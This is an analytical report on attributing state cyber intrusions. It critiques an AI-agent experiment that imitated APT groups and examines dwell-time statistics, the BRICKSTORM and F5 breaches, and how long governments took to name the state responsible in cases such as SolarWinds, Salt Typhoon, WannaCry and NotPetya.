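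High precision means less here because the researchers wrote the model's instructions from the same ATT&CK pages they used to score it. They also compared each run only with the group it was supposed to imitate. Many groups share techniques, so an APT29 run might have matched APT28's page almost as well, which would have given an analyst little reason to blame APT29 in particular. A run with no assigned group would have shown how much of the match came from the instructions.

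The paper's abstract also claims that the imitations were good enough to pass for the real groups. But in the discussion, the researchers write that the runs bore "little resemblance to their assigned profiles", and that defenders could not tell the groups apart because the behaviour was too generic. They say this partly because the model used only 4 to 34 per cent of the techniques in each profile that were possible on these networks. The difference matters because a convincing imitation could lead a government to accuse the wrong state, while generic behaviour is more likely to leave it without a suspect.

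The evidence for generic behaviour comes mainly from the start of each attack. Balassone and colleagues report that all 20 runs opened with the same scanning and password guessing, though their own list for one military run does not include active scanning. In eight of the ten company runs, the model also took over the defenders' management software, which had preset passwords that gave every attacker the same opportunity. Differences between the groups appeared only later. The early uniformity is unsurprising, because the same model used the same tools and started from the same place. The researchers acknowledge that they used one attacking model and almost entirely one agent framework, and that others might behave differently. In a preliminary check with a second framework, they reproduced the profiles of APT28 and APT29 with similar precision.

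The model also used no custom malware in any run and did not try to remove forensic traces, so it did not imitate everything an analyst would examine. Saha and colleagues found that software distinguishes groups much better than techniques do, so the experiment mostly tested the less distinctive kind of evidence. An analyst who expected APT29 but found none of its malware would have reason to doubt that the group was responsible.

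Most importantly, nobody tried to attribute the attacks. The researchers asked the AI defenders only to detect and stop the intruder, and they asked no human analyst to identify it. Nobody was therefore misled about the attacker's identity, and the experiment provides no error rate for attribution. A direct test would mix the records of these runs with records of real intrusions and ask analysts to name the attacker and state their confidence. The analysts would not be told which records were real.

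The researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Seven of the eleven work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes the agent framework they tested and one of the two defending models. Another works for the company that supplied the simulated networks. The paper declares no competing interests. These ties do not invalidate the measurements, but they are a reason for an independent team to repeat them before the word "collapse" is accepted.

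### What AI-run intrusions could change

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. If an operator can change an AI agent's habits by rewriting its instructions, habits may become as easy to replace as tools.

In an invented example, investigators think there is a one in five chance that a certain group carried out an intrusion. They then find habits that appear in 80 per cent of the group's operations and 5 per cent of other attackers' operations. The habits are sixteen times as likely if the group is responsible, which raises the probability from 20 to 80 per cent. If AI agents made these habits common enough to appear in 40 per cent of other attackers' operations, the probability would rise only to about 33 per cent. Imperfect imitation can therefore weaken this evidence, even if the group never changes its behaviour.

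How soon this matters depends on how many attackers let AI agents choose their methods. Balassone and colleagues cite Google's finding that real attackers now use malware that queries language models during an operation, and Anthropic has reported an espionage campaign run largely by AI. If several states relied on the same few models, their intrusions might look more alike even if none was trying to impersonate another. But an operator who uses a commercial model leaves account records and a log of instructions with the company that runs it. That evidence would not exist if he ran a model on his own machines.

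### Evidence missing from the tests

In all these studies, the software or the researchers had less evidence than a government would. Saha and colleagues excluded commercial intelligence feeds. These may describe some groups in more detail, although each feed usually reflects what one company can see. Rani and Shukla also used only published reports. Companies and governments can withhold their best evidence from such reports to avoid showing attackers how they were identified.

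Some of the tests also lacked context. In *Synthetic APTs*, all five imitated groups attacked the same two networks on the same orders, so an analyst could not have used motive to tell the groups apart. In a real intrusion, the choice of victim and stolen material helps narrow the list of suspects, whatever techniques the intruder used.

None of the tests included intercepted messages, informants or access to the attacker's own network. Such sources can identify a state even if its operators behave exactly like everyone else's. If the press accounts are right, the Dutch service watched Cozy Bear's workroom through a security camera, so it could identify the group without finding a technique that only the group used. An agency with such access probably makes fewer mistakes than the tests suggest. Outsiders cannot calculate how many fewer, but the agency could by checking its old attributions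 against what defectors or captured files later revealed.

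## How long state intruders stay undetected

The tests of attribution software all began with an intrusion that someone had already found. A state intruder may spend months or years in a network before anyone notices, and nobody can attribute the intrusion until then. Estimates of this period, called dwell time, come mainly from security companies' own cases. Researchers have also used published reports to measure how long past campaigns lasted.

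### Dwell time in Mandiant's cases

*M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual report from Google's Mandiant, covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, or how long intruders were inside before someone noticed them, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

That figure is a poor guide to espionage, because many of the cases involve criminals who want the victim to notice. Ransomware gangs, for example, lock a company's files and demand payment, and in 44 per cent of ransomware cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. The median for espionage was 122 days. Mandiant gives the same figure for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. It is unclear whether Mandiant calculated one median for both kinds of case together or two that happened to be equal. If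 it pooled them, the 122 days partly reflect how long employers take to detect a fraudulent hire, and the median for espionage alone could be higher or lower.

Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Outsiders alerted them in 34 per cent, down from 43 per cent, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14 per cent. Outsiders account for about 40 per cent of detections if we exclude the cases that attackers revealed, since spies have no reason to announce themselves. That figure still covers more than espionage, which Mandiant does not report separately.

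The speed of attribution can depend on who discovers the intrusion. An outsider who spots it may already be tracking the group responsible, as the Dutch service AIVD reportedly was when it warned the Americans about Cozy Bear. A victim who finds an unfamiliar program on a server usually begins with no knowledge of who put it there.

### Campaigns and attackers' servers

*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,509 reports on campaigns from 2014 to 2023, but could establish how long the campaign lasted in only 235 of them. Half of those campaigns lasted 137 days or less, and the full range was from one day to 1,766 days (nearly five years). The paper's introduction calls 137 days the average, but its account of the distribution shows that it is the median.

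Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues' 137 days measure the length of a campaign, from its earliest known activity to its latest, whereas Mandiant's 122 days measure dwell time. A campaign can last much longer than any one intrusion because it can have many victims. If a group broke into five companies one after another and each caught it after 30 days, the campaign would have lasted 150 days and the dwell time would have been 30.

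A campaign's recorded length can also be too short. The campaign recorded as lasting one day was the attack that shut down the French broadcaster TV5Monde in April 2015. The attackers probably needed more than a day to get in and prepare, so the recorded date may be only the day the damage became visible. The researchers also excluded campaigns for which they knew only the year. These may include some of the longest, since old traces are harder to date.

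Avgetidis, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2025), in *From Concealment to Exposure*, studied the attackers' infrastructure instead. They took domain names from 2,188 reports on 405 threat groups and used historical records to find when the attackers had connected each domain to an IP address. The attackers did this an average of 317 days before the first public report of the domain. The median was 187 days, although another breakdown in the paper gives 251. By comparison, the researchers cite detection times of 21 hours for phishing and 11 days for password-stealing malware.

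Avgetidis and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on the time to detection, because they include the time taken to write and publish each report, which can come out long after the victim has found the intruder. Security software also tends to distrust new domains, so attackers may set one up long before they use it, and the measured period can begin before they have entered any network.

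| Measurement | Starts with | Ends with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all cases | Entry into the victim's network | Detection | Median 14 days |
| Mandiant, espionage and North Korean IT workers | Entry into the victim's network | Detection | Median 122 days |
| Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues | Earliest known activity of the campaign | Latest known activity | Median 137 days |
| Avgetidis and colleagues | Attackers connect a domain to an address | First public report | Median 187 days, mean 317 days |

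The gap between the median of 187 days and the mean of 317 days in the last row comes from a few very long cases, which raise a mean much more than a median. If five intrusions lasted 5, 10, 14, 60 and 900 days, the median would be 14 days and the mean 198. The median better describes a typical case, while the mean better reflects the total time intruders spend undetected, most of which may come from one or two cases.

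### BRICKSTORM and the F5 breach

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), which Google published on 24 September 2025, describes intrusions into US law firms, technology companies and outsourcing firms. The intruders installed BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that gave them continued access. Mandiant had been responding to these cases since March 2025 and found that the intruders had stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. Google did not publish entry dates for individual victims, but an intrusion of average length discovered in March 2025 would have begun around February 2024.

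The 393-day figure is a mean for one set of cases, so it does not show that these intruders typically stayed three times as long as other spies. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, called the group the most prevalent adversary in the United States over the past several years (Bloomberg Government, *‘Most Prevalent’ Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms*, 2025). According to Paganini's *Google warns of Brickstorm backdoor targeting U.S. legal and tech sectors* (2025), Google had first described the malware in April 2024.

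The intruders lasted so long partly because they hid on network appliances, special-purpose devices such as firewalls and the gateways through which staff connect from home. Companies detect many intrusions with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that flags suspicious behaviour on ordinary computers but cannot run on these appliances. Yoder and colleagues add that companies often keep poor inventories of their appliances and leave them out of central logging. Even an investigator who suspects an appliance may find little evidence on it. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that these devices have little storage and that some of the malware runs only in memory.

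The intruders could probably capture passwords from an appliance and use them to log in elsewhere as if they were staff. They often moved on to servers running VMware, which lets one physical machine host many virtual ones. In at least two cases they copied a virtual machine that held important credentials and read files from the copy without switching it on, so the security software inside it never ran. In one log that Google published, the intruder deleted the copy within half an hour of starting to make it.

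Finding one of these backdoors did not necessarily end the intrusion. The intruders usually kept two or more other compromised appliances in reserve. After one company had begun investigating, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM there and set it to stay silent until a date months away.

A breach of F5, a US company whose BIG-IP products manage and secure network traffic, lasted even longer. Insurance Journal (2025), citing unnamed people briefed by the company, reported that the intruders got in during late 2023 through F5 software that the company had left exposed to the internet. F5 declined to comment on this account. The Hacker News (2025) reported that F5 told US regulators it had learned of the breach on 9 August 2025. According to the filing by F5 (2025), the Justice Department determined on 12 September that delaying public disclosure was warranted. The company disclosed the breach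 on 15 October.

If the sources are right about the entry date, the intruders were inside F5's network for at least 19 months before the company noticed, and the public learned of the intrusion 67 days later. F5 blamed a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" but did not name the state. The public case against China rests mostly on anonymous sources. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing such sources, reported that F5 had sent customers a guide to finding BRICKSTORM. This suggests F5 had found the same malware, but another group could have obtained it.

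The intruders took some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws F5 had not disclosed. Anyone with that material could look for ways into F5 customers' networks. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* counted more than 600,000 machines behind BIG-IP devices exposed to the internet. F5 could not warn their owners until it learned of the theft.

### What expired logs destroy

Most organisations delete old logs to make room for new ones, and Mandiant calls keeping them for 90 days standard. If such an organisation discovers an intruder 393 days after he got in, it has lost the logs from the first ten months, including the day he entered. Yoder and colleagues report that the logs of the initial entry were gone in many of the BRICKSTORM cases, so investigators could not establish how the intrusion had begun.

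The missing months may contain the most useful evidence for attribution. An intruder who has just arrived has to explore an unfamiliar network, and may connect from an address or try a tool that he later abandons. Logs from that period could link him to earlier intrusions or reveal a mistake, and would extend the record of his working hours. When the logs survive, a long stay can help investigators, as it did when Mandiant recorded two years of logins by APT1.

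The F5 intruders may have deliberately waited for the logs to expire. Techzine's *Hackers were two years inside F5* relays a Bloomberg report, again based on unnamed sources, that they lay low for months until the forensic records had gone. After the breach, NHS England (2025) advised health organisations in England to keep key logs from F5 devices for 180 days, which is twice the usual period but less than a third of the time the intruders reportedly spent inside F5.

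Some intruders also destroy evidence. Mandiant has seen them clear system logs and disguise changes to files. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the backdoor had disappeared from the machines, and investigators found it only in old backups. The intruders had also used different domains and different copies of the malware for each victim, so investigators could not link the cases by matching either one.

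Google nevertheless attributed the intrusions to the threat group UNC5221 and closely related groups that it suspects of links to China. Enough evidence of the intruders' behaviour had survived to connect the cases. For instance, they copied virtual machines mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in China. Yoder and colleagues mention these hours to help defenders search their logs, not as proof of nationality.

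Investigators can sometimes recover lost information from outside the victim's network. Avgetidis and colleagues found that 73.6 per cent of the attackers' IP addresses were no longer linked to their domains by the time of the first public report, but historical internet records still showed the connection. Investigators need to use those records carefully, because they can also include addresses unrelated to the attack. One domain from the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a software company's updates, had pointed to 20 addresses over the years, only one of which was part of the attack. The rest mostly belonged to placeholder pages or to servers that security companies and others had set up to take over malicious domains.

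A victim that learns an attacker's address needs old logs to check whether any of its machines ever contacted that address. Avgetidis and colleagues calculate that an organisation would have to keep network logs for 19 to 25 months to cover 90 per cent of the attackers' addresses. With 90 days of logs, a company may find no trace of a known attacker who left four months ago.

### Intrusions missing from the figures

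All of these figures cover only intrusions that were discovered and that the people counting knew about. Mandiant counts only cases that its consultants investigated. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues rely on published reports, and they warn that victims' reluctance to disclose or national security concerns may have distorted the dates. Avgetidis and colleagues start from domains that a report has already linked to a known group.

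Leaving out undiscovered intrusions can greatly lower the median. Suppose ten spies enter ten networks on the same day. Over the next 500 days, the victims find six of them, after 20, 60, 110, 134, 200 and 400 days, and the other four stay hidden. The median for the six is 122 days, which happens to match Mandiant's figure. The median for all ten is 300 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth shortest stays, however long the remaining four last. If seven spies had stayed hidden instead of four, making thirteen in all, the median would be the seventh shortest stay, which is longer than 500 days. A company that investigated only the six discovered cases would report 122 days either way.

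Statistical methods can account for intrusions that are still undetected, but only if the number of them is known. Nobody knows that number for state intruders, so nobody can correct the published figures this way.

The statistics probably also miss many short stays, because a company that removes an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire Mandiant or publish a report. For espionage, the missing long stays likely matter more. The BRICKSTORM intruders chose devices that few companies monitor and sometimes removed their own malware, and intruders who did the same more successfully would not appear in the data.

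Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. Kutscher thinks the rise in the overall median dwell time from 11 to 14 days likely reflects intruders' growing skill at evading defences. The full report links it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, and the share of espionage groups among those Mandiant observed did double, from 8 to 16 per cent. Better detection could also raise the median, for example if companies began searching their appliances properly and found intruders who had been there for three years.

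## How long governments take to name the state responsible

After a victim finds an intruder, investigators need time to work out who it was, and their government may then wait before saying so. Several databases record the dates of public attributions. None directly gives the length of this delay for espionage, but it can be roughly estimated from the dates of individual cases.

### What the databases measure

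Most attributions in EuRepoC's tracker come within four months of an incident's start, while some take 50 months or longer. These figures are a poor measure of how fast governments name spies, because they are measured from the start of the incident and include statements by companies and attackers. The tracker also counts every attribution separately, so if three companies blame the same group for one intrusion, it records three attributions.

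Governments can take years to name the state behind a group, even when the group publicly claimed its attacks much earlier. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16), which appeared in March 2022, floods websites with traffic to knock them offline and claims the attacks on its Telegram channel. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that Western governments at first treated it as a band of volunteers. On 9 December 2025, 45 months after the group appeared, the United States and partners published an advisory that traced it to a Russian youth-monitoring centre set up on the Kremlin's behalf.

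Statistics that combine attributions by attackers, companies and governments can hide how long governments take. Suppose a database holds 100 attributions, of which attackers made 50 within a week, companies made 35 within three months, and governments made 15 after nine months or more. Then 85 per cent of the attributions came within three months, although every government took at least nine.

EuRepoC also finds that the average delay has fallen over time. Governments may have become faster, but the average would also fall if attackers' own claims made up a larger share of the data. Recent delays also look short partly because incidents that have not yet been attributed are left out. If a government names the state behind a 2025 intrusion in 2029, that four-year delay is still missing from the average.

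The public may first hear of an incident long after it began. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* finds that outlets in nine EU countries report incidents an average of eight months after they begin, and in some cases after 108 months. This does not contradict the four-month figure, because a few very late reports can pull an average well above the typical delay.

A researcher could better estimate how long governments take by using EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024 and lists attributions in a separate file. The researcher could then separate government statements from other attributions, but the attribution lag would still be wrong if it were measured from the start of the incident instead of its discovery.

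### SolarWinds step by step

The SolarWinds case, which has an unusually full public record, shows why a single date for "the attribution" can mislead. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion program manages computer networks. The company's chief executive later dated the first suspicious activity in its network to January 2019. From March 2020, customers who updated Orion also installed a backdoor. About 18,000 customers were affected, but the intruders went further into a much smaller number, including fewer than ten US government agencies, according to Dark Reading's *FBI, CISA, NSA & ODNI Cite Russia in Joint Statement*.

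On 8 December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that a state with first-rate capabilities had broken into its network. Five days later it reported that the intruders had come in through Orion. FireEye gave them a neutral label, UNC2452, and named no country. Newspapers reported that day that unnamed officials blamed Russia.

On 16 December, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and ODNI issued the first joint statement by US agencies. They wrote that they had learned of the campaign "over the course of the past several days" (text reproduced by Marañon, 2020, in *Document*). They announced a joint group to coordinate the response but did not say who was responsible.

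Politicians were less cautious. On 18 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in a radio interview that the Russians were pretty clearly behind it. The next day President Trump suggested that it might have been China, which left the US government without a single public position.

The agencies published their own attribution on 5 January 2021, 28 days after FireEye's announcement. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), which ODNI and the National Security Agency (NSA) also signed, described the attacker as "likely Russian in origin" but did not name a Russian service. The agencies said they were still working to understand the scope of the incident. The Moscow Times' *Russia 'Likely' Behind SolarWinds Hack* (2021) noted that the statement contradicted the president. If the agencies used "likely" as ODNI's standards define it, they put the probability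 of Russian origin at 55 to 80 per cent.

Outsiders had not yet determined which Russian service was responsible, though some experts suspected the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. On 11 January, Kaspersky reported that the Orion backdoor resembled Kazuar, a program that researchers had linked to Turla, a different Russian group. Kaspersky listed several possible explanations, including a shared supplier and deliberate imitation. On 23 February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that substantial evidence pointed to Russian foreign intelligence and that his company had found nothing pointing elsewhere.

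The White House formally named the SVR on 15 April 2021 and said the intelligence agencies had high confidence in that judgement. It imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats the same day. Britain joined the accusation and said it was "highly likely" that the SVR was responsible.

The formal attribution came 128 days after FireEye's announcement and 100 days after the agencies had said that the attacker was probably Russian. The agencies may have spent part of those 100 days identifying which Russian intelligence service was responsible, and a new president also took office during that time. The wording doesn't show how much surer the agencies had become, because they gave only a likelihood in January and only a confidence level in April.

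### Seven espionage cases

The table below shows the same steps for seven well-known cases. A formal attribution here means a published statement, criminal charge or report in which a government body names the state as responsible without saying "likely". Leaks and ministers' remarks do not count. "None" means there was no prominent statement of that kind. The dates come mainly from the victims' and companies' disclosures, official statements, indictments and government inquiries.

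| Case | First known entry | Discovery | Public disclosure | First company to point to a country | First official remark or provisional statement | Formal government attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | May 2014 | 15 April 2015 | 4 June 2015 | June 2015 | 25 June 2015 | None |
| Equifax | May 2017 | 29 July 2017 | 7 September 2017 | None | None | 10 February 2020 |
| SolarWinds | January 2019 | By 8 December 2020 | 13 December 2020 | February 2021 | 18 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 |
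| Microsoft Exchange | 3 January 2021 | January 2021 | 2 March 2021 | 2 March 2021 | None | 19 July 2021 |
| Storm-0558 | May 2023 | Mid-June 2023 | 11 July 2023 | 11 July 2023 | July 2023 | 2 April 2024 |
| Salt Typhoon | 2021 or earlier | Before 25 September 2024 | 25 September 2024 | September 2024 | 25 October 2024 | 13 November 2024 |
| Czech foreign ministry | 2022 | Not published | 28 May 2025 | None | None | 28 May 2025 |

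The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) found an intruder in March 2014. While it was preparing to expel him, another got in with a contractor's login, and OPM discovered this second intrusion in April 2015. Unnamed officials blamed China as soon as the agency disclosed it in June, and on 25 June James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. No formal accusation followed. The closest statement to one came in February 2020, 58 months after the April 2015 discovery, when Attorney General William Barr included the OPM theft in a list of Chinese thefts of personal data while announcing charges in another case.

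The other case was Equifax, a credit-reporting company from which intruders took the personal data of about 145 million Americans. The company noticed the intrusion on 29 July 2017 and told the public in September. No US agency publicly named a state for more than two years, until prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military and identified their unit. This was the slowest formal attribution of the seven, measured from discovery, but also one of the most specific.

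In January 2021, the security company Volexity spotted intruders using previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which runs organisations' email servers. On 2 March, Microsoft released fixes and attributed the attacks with high confidence to Hafnium, its name for a group it described as state-sponsored and based in China. On 19 July, the US government, together with Britain, the EU and other allies, blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, and expressed "a high degree of confidence" in that finding. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, understates this confidence by citing the White House for the statement that Chinese government affiliates "likely" did it.

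Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a group that obtained one of the company's signing keys and used it to forge logins to email accounts, including those of US officials. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail in mid-June 2023. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July and called the group China-based, a judgement it soon said it held with moderate confidence. A joint advisory from CISA and the FBI the next day did not name China, although a senior NSA official described the intrusion as Chinese espionage at a conference later that month. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that included people from industry, published the first official report to name China without hedging. The White House made no separate accusation alongside it, so whether the report counts as a formal attribution is debatable.

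Attribution of the Salt Typhoon intrusions was much quicker, judging by the public dates. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 25 September 2024 that Chinese hackers had broken into US internet providers. Microsoft's name for the group already pointed to China. One month later the FBI and CISA wrote that they were investigating intrusions by "actors affiliated with the People's Republic of China". On 13 November they reported their first findings, confirming that such actors had compromised several telephone and internet companies. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company for its part in the intrusions, and in August agencies from 13 countries named two more. Some companies and agencies must have known of the intrusions before the newspaper did, so attribution took at least the 49 days between the press report and the November statement.

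On 28 May 2025 the Czech government announced that a Chinese group, APT31, had been spying on an unclassified network of its foreign ministry since 2022, and claimed a high degree of certainty. It did not say when it had discovered the intruders.

| Case | Months from entry | Months from discovery (attribution lag) | Months from disclosure | Confidence stated in the formal attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
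| OPM | No formal attribution | No formal attribution | No formal attribution | None |
| Equifax | 33 | 30 | 29 | None |
| SolarWinds | 27 | 4 | 4 | High |
| Microsoft Exchange | 6 | 6 | 5 | High |
| Storm-0558 | 11 | 10 | 9 | None |
| Salt Typhoon | At least 34 | At least 2 | 2 | None |
| Czech foreign ministry | 29 to 41 | Unknown | 0 | High |

Five of the seven cases have a formal attribution and a known or latest possible discovery date. Their median attribution lag is six months, with a range of two to thirty. Leaving out OPM makes governments look faster than they were, because its lag is longer than any of the others, whether it ended with Barr's remark or never ended. Including OPM as the longest of six cases raises the median to eight months. The Czech lag could be anything from a few weeks to more than three years, which puts the median for all seven cases between six and ten months.

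That estimate depends on whether the review board's report on Storm-0558 counts as a formal attribution. If it does not, Storm-0558 joins OPM among the cases without one, and the median of the six cases other than the Czech one is 18 months. That is halfway between Exchange and Equifax, where there are few cases. With so few cases overall, the range is a better guide than any median. A victim who has just discovered a state intrusion could reasonably expect a formal accusation after two months, after two and a half years, or not at all.

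The median delay measured from first entry is much longer, at roughly 27 to 33 months, depending on when the Czech and Salt Typhoon intrusions began. Most of the difference between this figure and the attribution lag is time before anyone knew about the intrusions.

### Cases outside the table

The seven cases were chosen because they are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Six of the victims were American, and China was the suspect in six cases. The United States accuses other states more often than most governments do. In Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's comparison of 164 official attributions by four countries, the United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6.

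Governments named the state responsible faster in some less famous cases. On 8 December 2024 a software supplier told the US Treasury that an intruder had used a stolen key to reach Treasury workstations. Twenty-two days later, on 30 December, the Treasury told Congress that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The FBI and the intelligence agencies had helped, and the Treasury said it based the attribution on "available indicators". A letter to Congress is also a smaller diplomatic step than a White House announcement with sanctions.

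Germany took longer. Intruders broke into its air traffic control company in August 2024, and Rottinger and colleagues note that the press reported suspicions of Russia shortly afterwards. The German government officially blamed APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, in December 2025, about fifteen months after the breach. Adding the Treasury and German cases to the seven keeps the estimate between six and ten months, because the Treasury case falls below the median and the German case above it.

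In December 2025, US and Canadian agencies attributed the use of the BRICKSTORM malware to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. This was three months after Google published its suspicion of Chinese involvement and about nine months after Mandiant began responding to the first of the intrusions.

Published delays are too short because they exclude cases in which nobody has named a state, such as the F5 breach, which the company blamed on an unnamed state. A database of attributions omits such a case until somebody makes an accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* lists only operations with a suspected state sponsor, and it warns that governments and companies may withhold what they know. It also over-represents English-speaking victims. An intrusion discovered at a ministry that neither publishes in English nor hires a Western security company may never appear in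 it.

### Attacks that cause visible damage

Victims usually notice an attack that destroys data at once, so time spent undetected adds little to the delay in attribution. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* argues that physical damage can also help investigators work out the attacker's aim, while attributing espionage takes a sustained effort. Governments might also feel more pressure to respond when hospitals or ports stop working. Three large attacks give some indication of whether governments name the state responsible sooner after destructive attacks than after espionage.

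| Attack | Began | First company to report a link or resemblance to a known group | Intelligence finding that reached the press | Formal US and UK attribution | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 15 May 2017 | June 2017, moderate confidence | 18–19 December 2017 | 220 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 30 June 2017 | November 2017, high confidence | 15 February 2018 | 233 days |
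| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 31 March 2022 | March 2022 | 10 May 2022 | 75 days |

WannaCry encrypted files on about 230,000 computers in some 150 countries and demanded a ransom. British hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 treatments as a result. Kaspersky reported after three days that part of WannaCry's code resembled malware used by Lazarus, the North Korean group, and Symantec published a fuller case for the link a week later. According to SWP, one clue was that WannaCry used the same passwords for its compressed files as malware from an earlier attack on Sony Pictures. *The Washington Post* reported on 14 June that the NSA had linked the attack to North Korea's military intelligence service with moderate confidence. The public accusation came in December. *Case studies in the attribution of cyber operations* (Kenny, 2020) lists the United States, Britain and Australia as the accusers,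 with three other states in support, and quotes the British judgement as "highly likely".

SWP gives both June and December 2017 as the date of the US attribution. Both are defensible, because the June date refers to a leaked intelligence assessment and the December date to an official accusation.

NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian tax program to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. It displayed a ransom demand, which at first made it look criminal, but victims could not recover their data even if they paid. The security company ESET linked it to a known group after three days. On 1 July, four days after the attack, Ukraine's security service accused Russia's special services. Kenny notes that Ukraine had also been quick to blame Russia for the 2015 attack on its power grid.

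The attribution lag for NotPetya is four days if measured to Ukraine's accusation, and almost eight months if measured to the later, coordinated one. The gap is partly due to differences in evidence. Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces and had good reason to suspect Moscow, while governments further away accepted the conclusion later, with more intelligence to support it. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2018 that the CIA had concluded with high confidence the previous November that Russia was responsible. Five governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Denmark, then blamed Russia in February, and Kenny lists eight more that supported them.

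These leaks give a rare view of the time between private and public attribution by the United States, which was about three months for NotPetya and about six months for WannaCry. Agencies had only moderate confidence in their WannaCry attribution in June, so they may have spent some of those six months strengthening their case.

Governments named the state behind the attack on Viasat faster. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to one of the company's satellites. The outage also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. The press reported in March that US analysts blamed Russian military intelligence. The EU, Britain, the United States and others named Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. The timing of the attack made Russia an obvious suspect, and most of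 the accusers had already imposed heavy sanctions on it.

Governments can be faster still. On 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack flooded the websites of Ukrainian banks and the defence ministry with traffic. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence three days later. Investigating this kind of attack doesn't require a long search for stolen data, and both governments were then publishing intelligence about Russia's plans almost daily.

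Excluding Ukraine's early accusation, the median lag for WannaCry, NotPetya and Viasat is a little over seven months, no shorter than the median for espionage measured from discovery. Investigations start months or years earlier when damage is visible, but there is little evidence that visible damage speeds up the accusation that follows. The two fastest cases both date from the weeks around the invasion of Ukraine, so the war may explain their speed better than the damage does.

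Norway also took months to attribute a smaller attack. In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in the west of the country, and water ran for hours before anyone noticed. The head of Norway's police security service publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers in August.

### What companies do first

Companies usually publish first. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (2021) covers attributions of state-sponsored operations between 2015 and early 2020. Private bodies alone made 65 per cent of them, public bodies alone 25 per cent, and both together 10 per cent. The "private" category includes victims and news outlets as well as security companies. Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues argue that companies can combine and publish information much faster than governments because they need not worry about diplomatic escalation or classified sources.

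Microsoft named China on the day it disclosed each of the Exchange and Storm-0558 intrusions. Counting from disclosure understates how long this took, because Microsoft had known about the Exchange flaws since early January and about Storm-0558 since mid-June. Measured from those dates, Microsoft took about eight weeks to name China in the Exchange case and just under four weeks in the Storm-0558 case. The US government took six months in the Exchange case and nearly ten months in the Storm-0558 case.

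Those company statements also claimed less than a government attribution does. Symantec thought Lazarus was very probably behind WannaCry, but added that the attack looked more like crime than a state campaign. FireEye said only that the attackers at least shared software development resources with North Korean spies, which might mean no more than common code or tools. Before publicly blaming North Korea, a government has to be satisfied that the group acted for the state in this attack.

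Kenny separates these two steps, linking an attack to a group and linking the group to a state, and complains that official statements often combine them. A government needs to take the second step only once for each group, as long as the group keeps the same employer. *apt group attribution*, a public list of government statements, records that Britain said in October 2018 that APT28 was almost certainly the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Since then, British investigators who recognise APT28 in a network have been able to attribute the intrusion to Russia and the GRU without repeating the second step. They can't do this with a new group, or with an intruder who works hard to avoid resembling any known group.

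In some of the slow cases, the public could not rely on companies for an earlier attribution. After the Equifax breach, no security company made a prominent case against China before prosecutors did. For SolarWinds, US agencies publicly pointed to Russia seven weeks before Microsoft's president did, even though FireEye and Microsoft had seen much of the technical evidence. FireEye gave the intruders a neutral label, which suggests that it could not match them to a group it already knew, or was not yet willing to name one.

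Governments can also take a long time to confirm a company's correct attribution. In April 2017, the consultancy PwC and the defence company BAE Systems described a campaign called Cloud Hopper, in which the Chinese group APT10 broke into firms that run other companies' computer systems. The United States, Britain and three allies formally blamed China twenty months later, in December 2018. Britain judged that APT10 was "almost certainly" responsible. By then, APT10 had been reading its victims' files for years, and its members had known since the PwC report that investigators were tracking them.

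European sanctions took longer than any of these accusations. The EU sanctioned people and organisations over WannaCry, NotPetya and Cloud Hopper in July 2020, more than three years after both WannaCry and PwC's report on Cloud Hopper. In October 2020 it imposed sanctions over a 2015 intrusion into the German parliament. Governments with very different intelligence services take time to agree, and many EU members depended on evidence from the United States and Britain.

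Joint statements remain rare in Europe. Rottinger and colleagues recorded no joint attribution in 2025 for a specific incident against an EU member, compared with five for incidents elsewhere. But the EU and NATO both supported the Czech accusation on the day Prague made it, which suggests that the Czech government had shown its allies the case beforehand.

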